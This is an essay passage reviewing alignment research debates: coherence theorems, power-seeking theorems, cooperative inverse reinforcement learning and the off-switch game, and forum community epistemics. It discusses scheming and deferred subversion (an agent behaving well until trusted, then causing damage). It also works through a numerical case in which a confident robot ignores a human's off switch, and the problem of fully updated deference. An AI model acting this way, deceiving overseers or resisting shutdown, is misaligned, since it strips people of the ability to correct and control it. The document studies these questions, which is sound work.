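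In February 2020, Carlier and Davidson examined the economics in detail in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They thanked Christiano, Hanson and several economists for comments, so the post had more expert scrutiny before publication than most forum writing gets. They found the comparison with AI alignment reasonable but thought economists' results don't transfer easily. Economists rarely model agents who are more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in assumptions change the results. Principal-agent relationships are also only one part of AI risk scenarios, so agency rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong.

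That weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't help Christiano much either. If the models have little bearing on AI systems, they neither refute nor support his story. One commenter on the post took this as a reason to apply economists' methods to AI even where their existing results don't apply.

Another commenter got the authors to revise a claim about rents. The new version said that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring give AI agents some rents, but the commenter still objected, asking why imperfect monitoring should produce rents if the agent has no other advantage. In the simple model it doesn't, unless there is a limit on punishment. If the principal could pay 12.5 for success and charge 12.5 for failure, the gap would still be 25 and effort would still be worthwhile, but the agent's average pay would be 10 and its rent zero. Economists call this limit "limited liability", a term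 nobody used in the exchange.

Alignment researchers had been reading this literature before Hanson complained. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*) argued that developers who specify goals for AI systems face the same difficulty as people who write contracts. A contract for a crop of peas may leave out what happens if the peas are rotten, and an AI system's goals will leave out similar cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that alignment researchers learn how lawyers and economists handle these gaps. Christiano's scenario is an extension with a shared motive, because he asked an economist's question about agents that economists hadn't studied. Knowing the literature might have led him to say which assumptions about monitoring and punishment his scenario needs.

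A more recent form of the complaint is that alignment writing gives new names to existing concepts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) discusses *scheming*, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own. It claims that recent terms such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people with private information.

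The charge of repeating known results is plausible for deferred subversion, in which an agent behaves well until it has gained enough trust to do real damage. In 1985 the economist Joel Sobel published a model of an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy. The enemy tells the truth about small matters so that the listener will believe a lie about a large one. But Sobel's listener knows that the adviser may be an enemy and can work out what an enemy would do, while people who deploy an AI system may not know what goals it could have, or whether it has any.

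## Conclusions stated more strongly than the argument supports

Forum authors who know the older literature and prove something new can still draw too strong a conclusion from it, as Wentworth did when he called a claim about his summaries "basically proven". The second premise of the rigor objection is that this happens often in forum writing. There are three main ways to do it:

- *Miscitation*: an author cites a theorem for a claim that nobody proved.
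- *Overextension*: an author applies a true theorem where its assumptions don't hold.
- *Lost hedges*: a writer repeats someone else's careful claim without the qualifications.

Two disputes in alignment theory cover all three. One is about the claim, spread largely through forum posts, that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility. The other is about peer-reviewed theorems on power-seeking.

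### Coherence arguments

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Alignment writers have argued since about 2007 that capable AI systems will act as if they were maximising this sum. They care about the conclusion because they expect such systems to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructed the argument:

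1. According to certain theorems, an agent that we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow *dominated strategies*. These leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley went through the theorems that alignment writers cite for the first step and concluded that none of them establishes it.

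| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | The same link |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can inflict a sure loss on an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
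| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility under some probabilities | A reason to accept its assumption that preferences are complete and transitive |

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are completeness, transitivity and two conditions on gambles, independence and continuity. Most of the dispute is about *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of exploitation and, in Thornley's view, overlooked completeness.

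Completeness requires more than choosing something when forced to choose. Someone might be unable to decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't decide, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

### The money pump and the way out

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in a loss. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one against incomplete preferences in 1997. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, then B for A−. The agent's preferences don't rule out either trade, and if it accepts both, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

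The agent's preferences don't require it to accept both trades either. Thornley proposed a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that traded A for B remembers A, so it refuses A− and keeps B. It hasn't lost anything by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule would be of little use if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proved that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. In that case, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

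The rule does require the agent to remember what it gave up earlier, because its choice between B and A− depends on that. Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, thinks that what is rational now can't depend on past options that are no longer available. He used this principle to build a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it at every step. Thornley answered that Gustafsson was arguing about rationality, while the alignment argument is supposed to predict behaviour. An AI system could follow the rule anyway, and then neither pump would work on it.

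### What economists already had

Economists had been studying agents with incomplete preferences for decades. Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles if those preferences still satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set does.

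Two functions are enough for the money pump:

| | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Second function | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both functions rank A above A−, but they disagree about B. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, proved a related result for agents whose probabilities are also subjective. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, pointed out that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life and argued that decision theory should advise people who have them. The escape rule also resembles Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which was in print by 1990 and which forum readers have compared with updateless decision theory.

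Wentworth had reached part of this on LessWrong in 2019. In *Why Subagents?* he repeated the usual description of the theorems, then singled out incomplete preferences as an exception. He proposed treating a system that has them as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. That is close to the set of utility functions in the 2004 theorem, so it counts as a rediscovery or a reframing, depending on whether he knew the theorem. His committee accepts only trades that it strictly prefers, which protects it from losses but can make it miss gains. If it doesn't prefer B to A, it refuses to swap A for B, even when it could then swap B for something better than A.

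### Was it an error?

Commenters objected to Thornley's title more than his mathematics. One, who had written an earlier critique of coherence arguments, proved a small theorem that an agent nobody can pump for money has no circular preferences. Thornley replied that people could call this a coherence theorem if they liked, but that having no circular preferences doesn't give an agent a utility function. The commenter agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but thought the definition was weird. Another critic said the same reasoning would justify a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", since Kenneth Arrow's theorem has assumptions too. A reader who agreed with Thornley called the title "a bit needlessly provocative".

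Thornley had therefore overstated his case a little. He had also written that nobody seemed to have challenged the first step before. The commenter disputed this, citing his own earlier post, where he had argued that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences at all.

Thornley and the commenter also disagreed about which of a theorem's assumptions an English summary should mention. The commenter argued that every summary leaves some out, and that an author should mention the ones readers might reject. By that standard, Thornley's complaint was reasonable, because many people would reject completeness once they saw an example. The commenter would rather have highlighted the assumption that the AI system has goals at all.

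Thornley listed fourteen papers, posts, wiki pages and talks that he thought contained the error, and some were more careful than others. Yudkowsky told readers that his demonstrations weren't the professional-grade theorems. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse in some situations, "though they may not arise". Another post on the list said, without either qualification, that theorems support the view that utility maximisers are inevitable.

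Some commenters objected instead that Thornley had misunderstood decision theory, which they said describes only behaviour. They argued that an agent which remembers what it turned down will look from outside as if it had a consistent utility function. Thornley answered with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same point, that expected utility can describe any behaviour if the utilities attach to whole histories. Coherence arguments therefore lack the theorem they need if the agent values outcomes. If it values histories, their conclusion is true but can't be used to predict what the agent will do.

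### Contracts and plans

In *Why Not Subagents?* (June 2023), Wentworth and Lorell defended the link to utility maximisation in another way. Wentworth now thought his 2019 post was wrong, because a committee with incomplete preferences would do better by agreeing to complete them. He and Lorell wrote the 2023 post in response to Thornley's prizewinning proposal to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

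They used two people choosing a pizza, each with a veto over any change:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can be stuck with mushroom if they can only get pepperoni by switching to anchovy first. John vetoes the switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

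Suppose that without the contract they get mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent. The contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the split becomes 20, 30 and 50. David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Since any committee with gaps like these can make such a contract, Wentworth and Lorell argued that the only stable preferences are those of a utility maximiser.

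Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged weak points in their argument. The two people in it have to agree about which trades are likely to come up, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. They also ignore the future while trading but think about it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that a designer or a training process might do the planning instead, and that a fuller version could use forward-looking agents throughout.

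Petersen (2023) replied two months later with formal results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, after getting comments on drafts from both Thornley and Wentworth. Under his rule, an agent compares whole plans, discards any that is strictly worse than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. In the money pump, the rule discards the plan that ends in A−, because one that ends in A was available. In Wentworth's missed-gain case, it discards the plan of keeping A, because another plan leads to something better. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the rule avoids both kinds of mistake, including when outcomes are uncertain, and keeps its preferential gaps.

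Petersen then dealt with a subtler worry, which he called *trammelling*. An agent that has to respect its past choices might gradually lose its freedom until it behaves like a utility maximiser anyway. He proved limits on how far this can go, even for agents that don't foresee their choices. He illustrated the ordinary case with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. An objector replied that Petersen had only moved all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan.

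Petersen refuted the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, by describing agents for which this is false. It may still be true that agents, or the people who build them, often have reason to fill in the gaps in the agents' preferences. The pizza contract supports this weaker claim under certain assumptions, but nobody in the exchange tested whether trained AI systems fill in these gaps.

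### After the forum debate

According to a summary by Riley Harris, Adam Bales rejected all three of the argument's premises in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that knowing this would let us predict what they do. He also argued that an agent can violate the continuity axiom without being exploited. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, even one in a billion. That is strange, but the agent gets the reduction in risk it paid for.

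*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Gustafsson, Bales and Petersen's forum post and concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than alignment writers have often presumed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness* still uses the phrase "coherence theorems" but briefly adds the missing qualification that they assume some axioms about preferences. Wentworth also became more precise. His *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) begins with a world in which nothing is random and considers only values attached to its final state.

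Philosophers still debate completeness. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine a coin flip that determines two people's lives. In one lottery, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In the other, heads gives both a slightly better artist's life and tails makes both bankers. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, but if the two careers are incomparable, none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Anyone who believes in incomparable lives therefore has to give up a plausible principle about how to rank lotteries. This is a serious argument for completeness, but it is about what is good, and someone could accept it without expecting AI systems to have complete preferences.

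### Power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalize another forum intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021). Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. An *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward possible.

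In a small example that illustrates the main idea, an agent can go left, to one final state, or right, to a choice between two. It stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. The three final rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

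You can get the same number without random draws by assigning the rewards 5, 3 and 1 to the final states in all six possible orders. Going right is best in four of them. The general theorem by Turner and colleagues has the same form. They took an arbitrary reward function, considered every version made by swapping rewards between states, and proved that under certain symmetries at least half of the versions make power-seeking optimal. They noted that these symmetries are common where an agent can be shut down, because shutdown leaves it with a single outcome. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the share to three-quarters in one example and suggests that in Pac-Man only one reward function in a million might make dying at once the best choice.

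"Power" here is a technical term for, roughly, the best long-run reward the agent can get from a state, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single final state has power 1/2 and a choice between two has power 2/3. In the example, seeking power therefore means preferring two options to one.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The figure of 2/3 depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. If the developers reward only the state on the left, going right is optimal with probability 0. If the modeller splits the left-hand outcome into three states, the probability falls to 2/5. If the agent cares only about its next reward, and the rewards for the first step on either side come from the same distribution, the probability is 1/2. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the answer seems to depend on what you believe about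 the reward function, which is why they counted over all the swapped versions, but developers don't choose a reward function by randomly swapping rewards between states.

The larger gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular. Turner later emphasised this himself, writing that the NeurIPS paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing agents try to maximise, and that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He was happier with the sequel, which also covers learned policies and many other ways of making decisions. Its key condition is that someone can redirect the decision-making procedure towards many different goals.

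Philosophers have criticised the step from the theorems to catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow considered which choices agents with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more choices open later. He found no bias towards the other behaviours on the standard list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results are at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examined several such theorems, including Turner's, and argued that the leading ones "face five challenges". An agent can keep its options open without permanently disempowering humanity, which is what people fear AI systems will do.

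The paper states its limits more clearly than most forum posts do. Its peer-reviewed theorems have exact definitions and conditions, so critics could easily find where the argument stops. It also makes "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible" and leaves learned policies to future work.

But the reviewers accepted the framing. The abstract in the conference proceedings opens with the speculation that AI agents would seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". This assumes that agents pursue the objectives their developers specify, which Turner later rejected. The current preprint has "their objectives" instead. On the forum, one critic had told Turner that simplified models can mislead as well as help, and asked why he thought his were useful. Reviewers also can't control what people remember, and many people will know the paper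 by its title.

### Comparison with machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers have complained about overstatement in their own field. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who later advised Redwood, describes papers that present speculation as explanation, credit a new design for gains that came from routine tuning, use mathematics to impress readers, or give technical concepts misleading everyday names. The last complaint would apply to "power" in Turner's theorems. But the paper gives examples without estimating how common these problems are, and conferences have changed since then. In 2021, for instance, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asks authors whether they discuss the limitations of their work.

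Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how often forum posts and machine-learning papers overstate their conclusions. The coherence dispute doesn't settle which do so more often, partly because Omohundro made the claim in a paper before it spread on LessWrong. Newer academic preprints also make bold claims. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting people say that two answers are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes from this that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". The missing option is a real defect, but how much harm it does is an empirical question.

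To compare how often forum posts and unreviewed preprints overstate their conclusions, someone could collect finished texts of both kinds on similar topics and ask experts whether each main conclusion goes beyond its support. The experts shouldn't know where a text came from, which would be hard to arrange because forum posts have a recognisable style. The sample would also have to be large. If 30 percent of preprints and 40 percent of posts overstate their conclusions, the measured gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 100 texts of each kind, so the study could easily miss it. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 3 points.

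### Epistemic status labels

Many forum authors try to remedy this by beginning a post with an *epistemic status*, a line or two about how confident they are and how much work they have done. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) wrote that the post was her current view but that she hadn't read everything on the topic even on LessWrong, "let alone more broadly". Few journal authors would admit this. It tells a reader who knows the economics of incomplete preferences that Grace may not know it, and the reader can mention it in a comment.

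A label that qualifies a whole post can still be lost when people quote single sentences from it. Wentworth and Lorell warned in their label that their post was neither fully rigorous nor maximally general, and said they hoped somebody else would make it so. Further down they wrote that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", and under the heading of AI alignment they wrote "So much for that idea". Ordinary quotation of either line would leave out the warning. Two of the wiki pages on Thornley's list contained the disputed claim even though they carried notices that nobody had finished reviewing them or assessed their quality.

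An author can also report uncertainty honestly and still leave out the assumption a conclusion depends on. Someone who claims 70 percent confidence hasn't told readers that the conclusion requires complete preferences, and readers can't check the percentage. Stating the condition in the claim itself would be more useful, as in "an agent with complete preferences that nobody can exploit". The condition would also be harder to lose, because anyone repeating the claim would have to cut words out of the middle of it.

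## Whether forum readers are too sympathetic to object

For about sixteen years, alignment writers repeated the claim that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility, before Thornley set out in detail what was missing. One possible explanation is the third premise of the rigor objection, that errors survive because forum readers are sympathetic to the authors' outlook. But "sympathetic" can describe quite different readers.

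Readers who already share an author's conclusion, for instance that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous, can still be good critics. Many mathematicians believe the Riemann hypothesis and still find errors in proposed proofs of it. Other readers let a weak step go because they like the conclusion or the author. A third group learned the subject from the same posts as the author. They may be strict, but they won't see a mistake they all learned from those posts.

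Premise 3 holds only if readers are lenient or have similar training. Their shared conclusions matter only if they lead to one of these. Leniency can be fixed by adding members who are willing to be unpleasant, and similar training by adding members who were trained differently. If 20 readers each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a mistake, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will notice it. If all 20 have the same blind spots, the chance may be little better than 10 percent.

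Readers' shared training seems to be the main reason few objected to the coherence claim. Economists had worked on incomplete preferences since 1962, and many people on LessWrong enjoyed arguing about decision theory, but few people seem to have known both literatures.

### A robot that doesn't know what you want

The best-documented dispute between an outside researcher and forum readers is about *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed it at the University of California, Berkeley, with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. Hadfield-Menell was finishing his doctorate and about to join the MIT faculty when Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2021). He is now on the board of the Alignment Journal, a new outlet for reviewed alignment research.

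In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and a machine learns to collect as much of it as possible. If the designer leaves something out, the machine pursues the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues instead described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward:

r(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

Here θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to infer θ from what the human does. The human therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal her wishes, and the robot has a reason to watch, ask or wait.

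A companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, applies the idea to a robot that a human can turn off. In an invented example, suppose the robot is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and gives +10 a 60 percent chance. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the human decide whether to turn it off, a human who never errs will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is the best option, worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

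This incentive shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, while the human makes the wrong decision 2 percent of the time. Acting is now worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7, so the robot should ignore the switch. With these payoffs, it defers only while it is more likely than the human to be wrong. More generally, a machine that has learned all it can about what people want may have no further reason to let them correct it, which LessWrong writers call the *problem of fully updated deference*.

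### The complaint

Hadfield-Menell spent five days on Twitter arguing about LessWrong with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, and about a dozen others. The exchange probably took place in 2025, since one participant said GPT-4, released in March 2023, had come out about two years earlier. Someone then compiled the threads into a 27,000-word LessWrong post, leaving out an earlier day of argument because its main example hadn't really checked out.

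Hadfield-Menell argued that the community seems "intentionally designed to prevent people with different intellectual commitments and approaches from participating". He told a story from graduate school about an economist who published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. In the paper, the economist argued that a certain property of alignment follows from certain assumptions, and readers could take this to suggest that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. According to Hadfield-Menell, the commenters didn't engage with the theory and kept insisting that the assumptions were false. The economist asked him what the point of posting was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

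He wouldn't name the economist or link to the post, so nobody can check the story. Habryka guessed that it was misleading, partly because he thought LessWrong was unusually good at distinguishing "if X then Y" from "X and Y". He thought most academic fields and the press were much worse at it.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who posts on the site, answered with a public example. He had co-written a post proposing that alignment problems at different boundaries, such as those between people, companies and AI systems, interact strongly. Yudkowsky's reply began, "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit thought the reply never considered what would follow if the problems did interact. Habryka agreed that the reply was rude but thought it made a fair point within the post's own framework by saying how one boundary differs from the others.

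Hadfield-Menell then turned to his own work on CIRL, which he had meant as a language for stating and comparing alignment problems, not as a solution to them. For ten years, he said, people from the LessWrong community sought him out at his lab, at workshops and at conferences to convince him that it wasn't a solution, which he already believed. The strongest claim he could find in the off-switch paper was that giving machines suitable uncertainty about their objectives "leads to safer designs". He didn't mind people calling the assumptions unrealistic, but thought theorists can't make progress if they refuse to consider useful simplifications. He had hoped readers would say that uncertainty about goals is important but insufficient, and then work on it.

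Hadfield-Menell also gave a published example, a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey that relaxed an assumption of the earlier work to allow for robots with a mistaken model of human preferences. Hadfield-Menell thought this implied that his own 2017 paper with Smitha Milli had ignored such mistakes, and he quoted the passage where it analyses them.

### Habryka's replies and Chan's middle position

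Habryka first answered that CIRL had, if anything, received too much attention. He counted over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on it on LessWrong, and said at least five full-time researchers had worked on it for years. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject.

Habryka's second point was that critics were responding to Russell, the more prominent co-author. In Habryka's account, Russell advocated CIRL in talks, correspondence and a popular book as the framework people should use to build AI. Habryka quoted a claim from Russell's side that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This holds for the robot above if the human never errs. If the human can err, a robot that is 99 percent sure is still uncertain but has no such incentive. Critics therefore had good grounds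 to attack the claim as Habryka quoted it.

Habryka pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He said he had watched how academics fared on the site and decided that posting wasn't worth the effort. He estimated that he had spent as many hours explaining the idea to LessWrong people in person as Habryka had spent studying it.

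They also disagreed about what a critic should read. Hadfield-Menell held that a paper is a fixed unit of work, so a critic should judge it by what it claims and take complaints about a popular book to the book's author. Habryka thought critics should use everything an idea's proponents have said, and that academics do so as well. You need only the paper to decide whether a theorem holds, but to decide whether labs should build AI around it, you have to look at the case people make for doing so. Habryka was right that LessWrong's critics could reasonably ask the second question, though Hadfield-Menell was also right to resent having to answer it for Russell.

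Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student in Russell's group at Berkeley who now works at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, agreed with parts of both accounts. He accepted that Russell had described the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't posted. But he guessed that the median commenter had never read the paper, or had read it only after hearing a lot of criticism of it. He added that median commenters largely determine votes and comments on LessWrong, though less so in the yearly Review. He also blamed MIRI for treating the two papers uncharitably.

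Hadfield-Menell's reading of CIRL was available on the forums, although Habryka had said that it appeared almost nowhere in writing. Rohin Shah, another member of the Berkeley group, had explained in a series of posts there that CIRL is "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". Shah linked to an interview, apparently the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, in which Hadfield-Menell called CIRL a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together. Chan recalled little discussion of this correction on the site.

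But academics misread CIRL too. Chan said that several people in the Berkeley group, as well as conference reviewers, had treated it as an algorithm. Some of the group also agreed with LessWrong's criticism. When another student there informally polled the others about a debate between Russell and Yudkowsky, two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky.

### Where the later threads went

Over the following days, Hadfield-Menell suggested that the community couldn't engage with him because it believed, almost religiously, that advanced AI must be perfectly rational and know its own goal fully, which would make alignment impossible. Such a belief would explain why the community didn't consider goal uncertainty. But Thornley's argument against a very similar premise appeared on LessWrong and started a long technical debate there, so the community can't be as unwilling to question the belief as he supposed.

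Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who had also spent years correcting misreadings of CIRL, described a narrower problem. When he writes that some measure would help bring about a good future with AI, or is necessary for one, someone almost always replies that it isn't sufficient, and other readers rarely point out that he never said it was. He has learned to open posts by warning that his proposal won't save the world on its own. He thought the site had improved considerably since GPT-4 came out, partly because readers could vote on agreement separately.

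Kulveit divided LessWrong's alignment readers into a large and varied group of active users, a smaller core around MIRI with shared tastes, and people who defer to that core. He thought Hadfield-Menell's criticism was basically wrong about the first group and most accurate about the last, whom nobody wants to defend. He thought the core's members reasoned well individually but less well as a group. Hadfield-Menell found this division convincing and said several people from the first group had engaged with him thoughtfully.

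On the fourth day Habryka wrote a long summary that conceded a good deal. A conversation with Filan the night before had shown him something he'd missed in the off-switch paper, and he agreed that Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL had received little attention. He had earlier estimated that a medium-sized post, taking 20 to 30 hours to write, would have fixed that. Hadfield-Menell declined to read the summary because it opened by disputing how academics behave, and Habryka responded with an insult. By then each was accusing the other of misrepresentation. Habryka had grounds, since Hadfield-Menell had summarised him as saying that deliberate misinterpretation is a good norm.

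Hadfield-Menell's complaint doesn't fit premise 3 well. The people he describes spent a decade seeking him out to tell him he was wrong, so they weren't too polite to object. Most of these encounters also took place in person, so they are weak evidence about criticism in forum comments. He alleges that readers criticised a paper they hadn't understood, which would be a failure of competence.

### What the community believes

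Surveys leave little doubt that people close to the forums share the view that the risk of catastrophe is substantial. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), safety and strategy researchers gave median answers of 20 and 30 percent to two questions about the chance that AI leaves the future drastically worse than it could have been. In a February 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, 59 respondents gave a median chance of 25 percent, and a mean of 34, that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. In Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), researchers who had published at machine-learning venues gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of about 5 percent. The questions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, and none of these surveys sampled LessWrong's ordinary readers.

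High figures also don't show that nobody has objected. In a forecasting project funded by Open Philanthropy, sceptics about AI risk and experts who were worried about it spent eight weeks reading background material and arguing with each other. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried expert put it at 25 percent. The two medians were almost as far apart at the end.

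Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people come to share these views in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career on their advice and ends up building language models at a technology company.

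That career shows how shared training could arise, since the same institutions supply the student's reading, job prospects and audience. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, so their study can't show that its members miss more errors than other researchers do. They also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, such as the critics who work on AI's present harms, so the study can't show whether the safety community is more closed than other academic specialities.

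A link to the study on LessWrong drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find its main point, the poster explained that the paper was somebody else's, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed or defended the argument. Link posts often get little attention, so this is weak evidence about how the site's readers respond to outside criticism.

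*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar risk in outreach programmes. Many people who run these programmes aren't experts in machine learning. They want participants to go on to useful work, so they have less reason to worry about whether their arguments are solid. Some participants may come to believe that AI risk is important without having met a strong counterargument.

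Selection could produce agreement even if everyone reasoned honestly. If 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk, and 100 find it convincing and join the field while 900 leave with objections, everyone in the comments afterward will have found the case convincing. The people best placed to spot a flaw in it might be among the 900, who won't be there to comment.

Social ties could make those who stay more lenient. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. A few donors linked to effective altruism fund much of the work. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article quotes researchers who compared studies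 of scheming AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago and warned that a small set of overlapping authors may over-interpret what their models do. Their warning is about papers rather than forum posts. The article praises the detailed, good-faith discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it says are rare in traditional venues, but it also says that LessWrong has endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. It cites David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who wrote on LessWrong that such claims lead some established academics to see its users as very confident and badly informed.

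### How readers treat dissent

Forum readers don't simply reward agreement, since several dissenting posts have done well. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope's long attack on Yudkowsky's pessimism, drew grateful comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader called it one of the best things they had read in recent years on the big picture of alignment. Another wanted more posts by people with a machine-learning background who weren't already part of the community. But thanking a writer doesn't test the argument, and a third reader admitted to not following some of the technical parts, so readers can be lenient towards a critic too.

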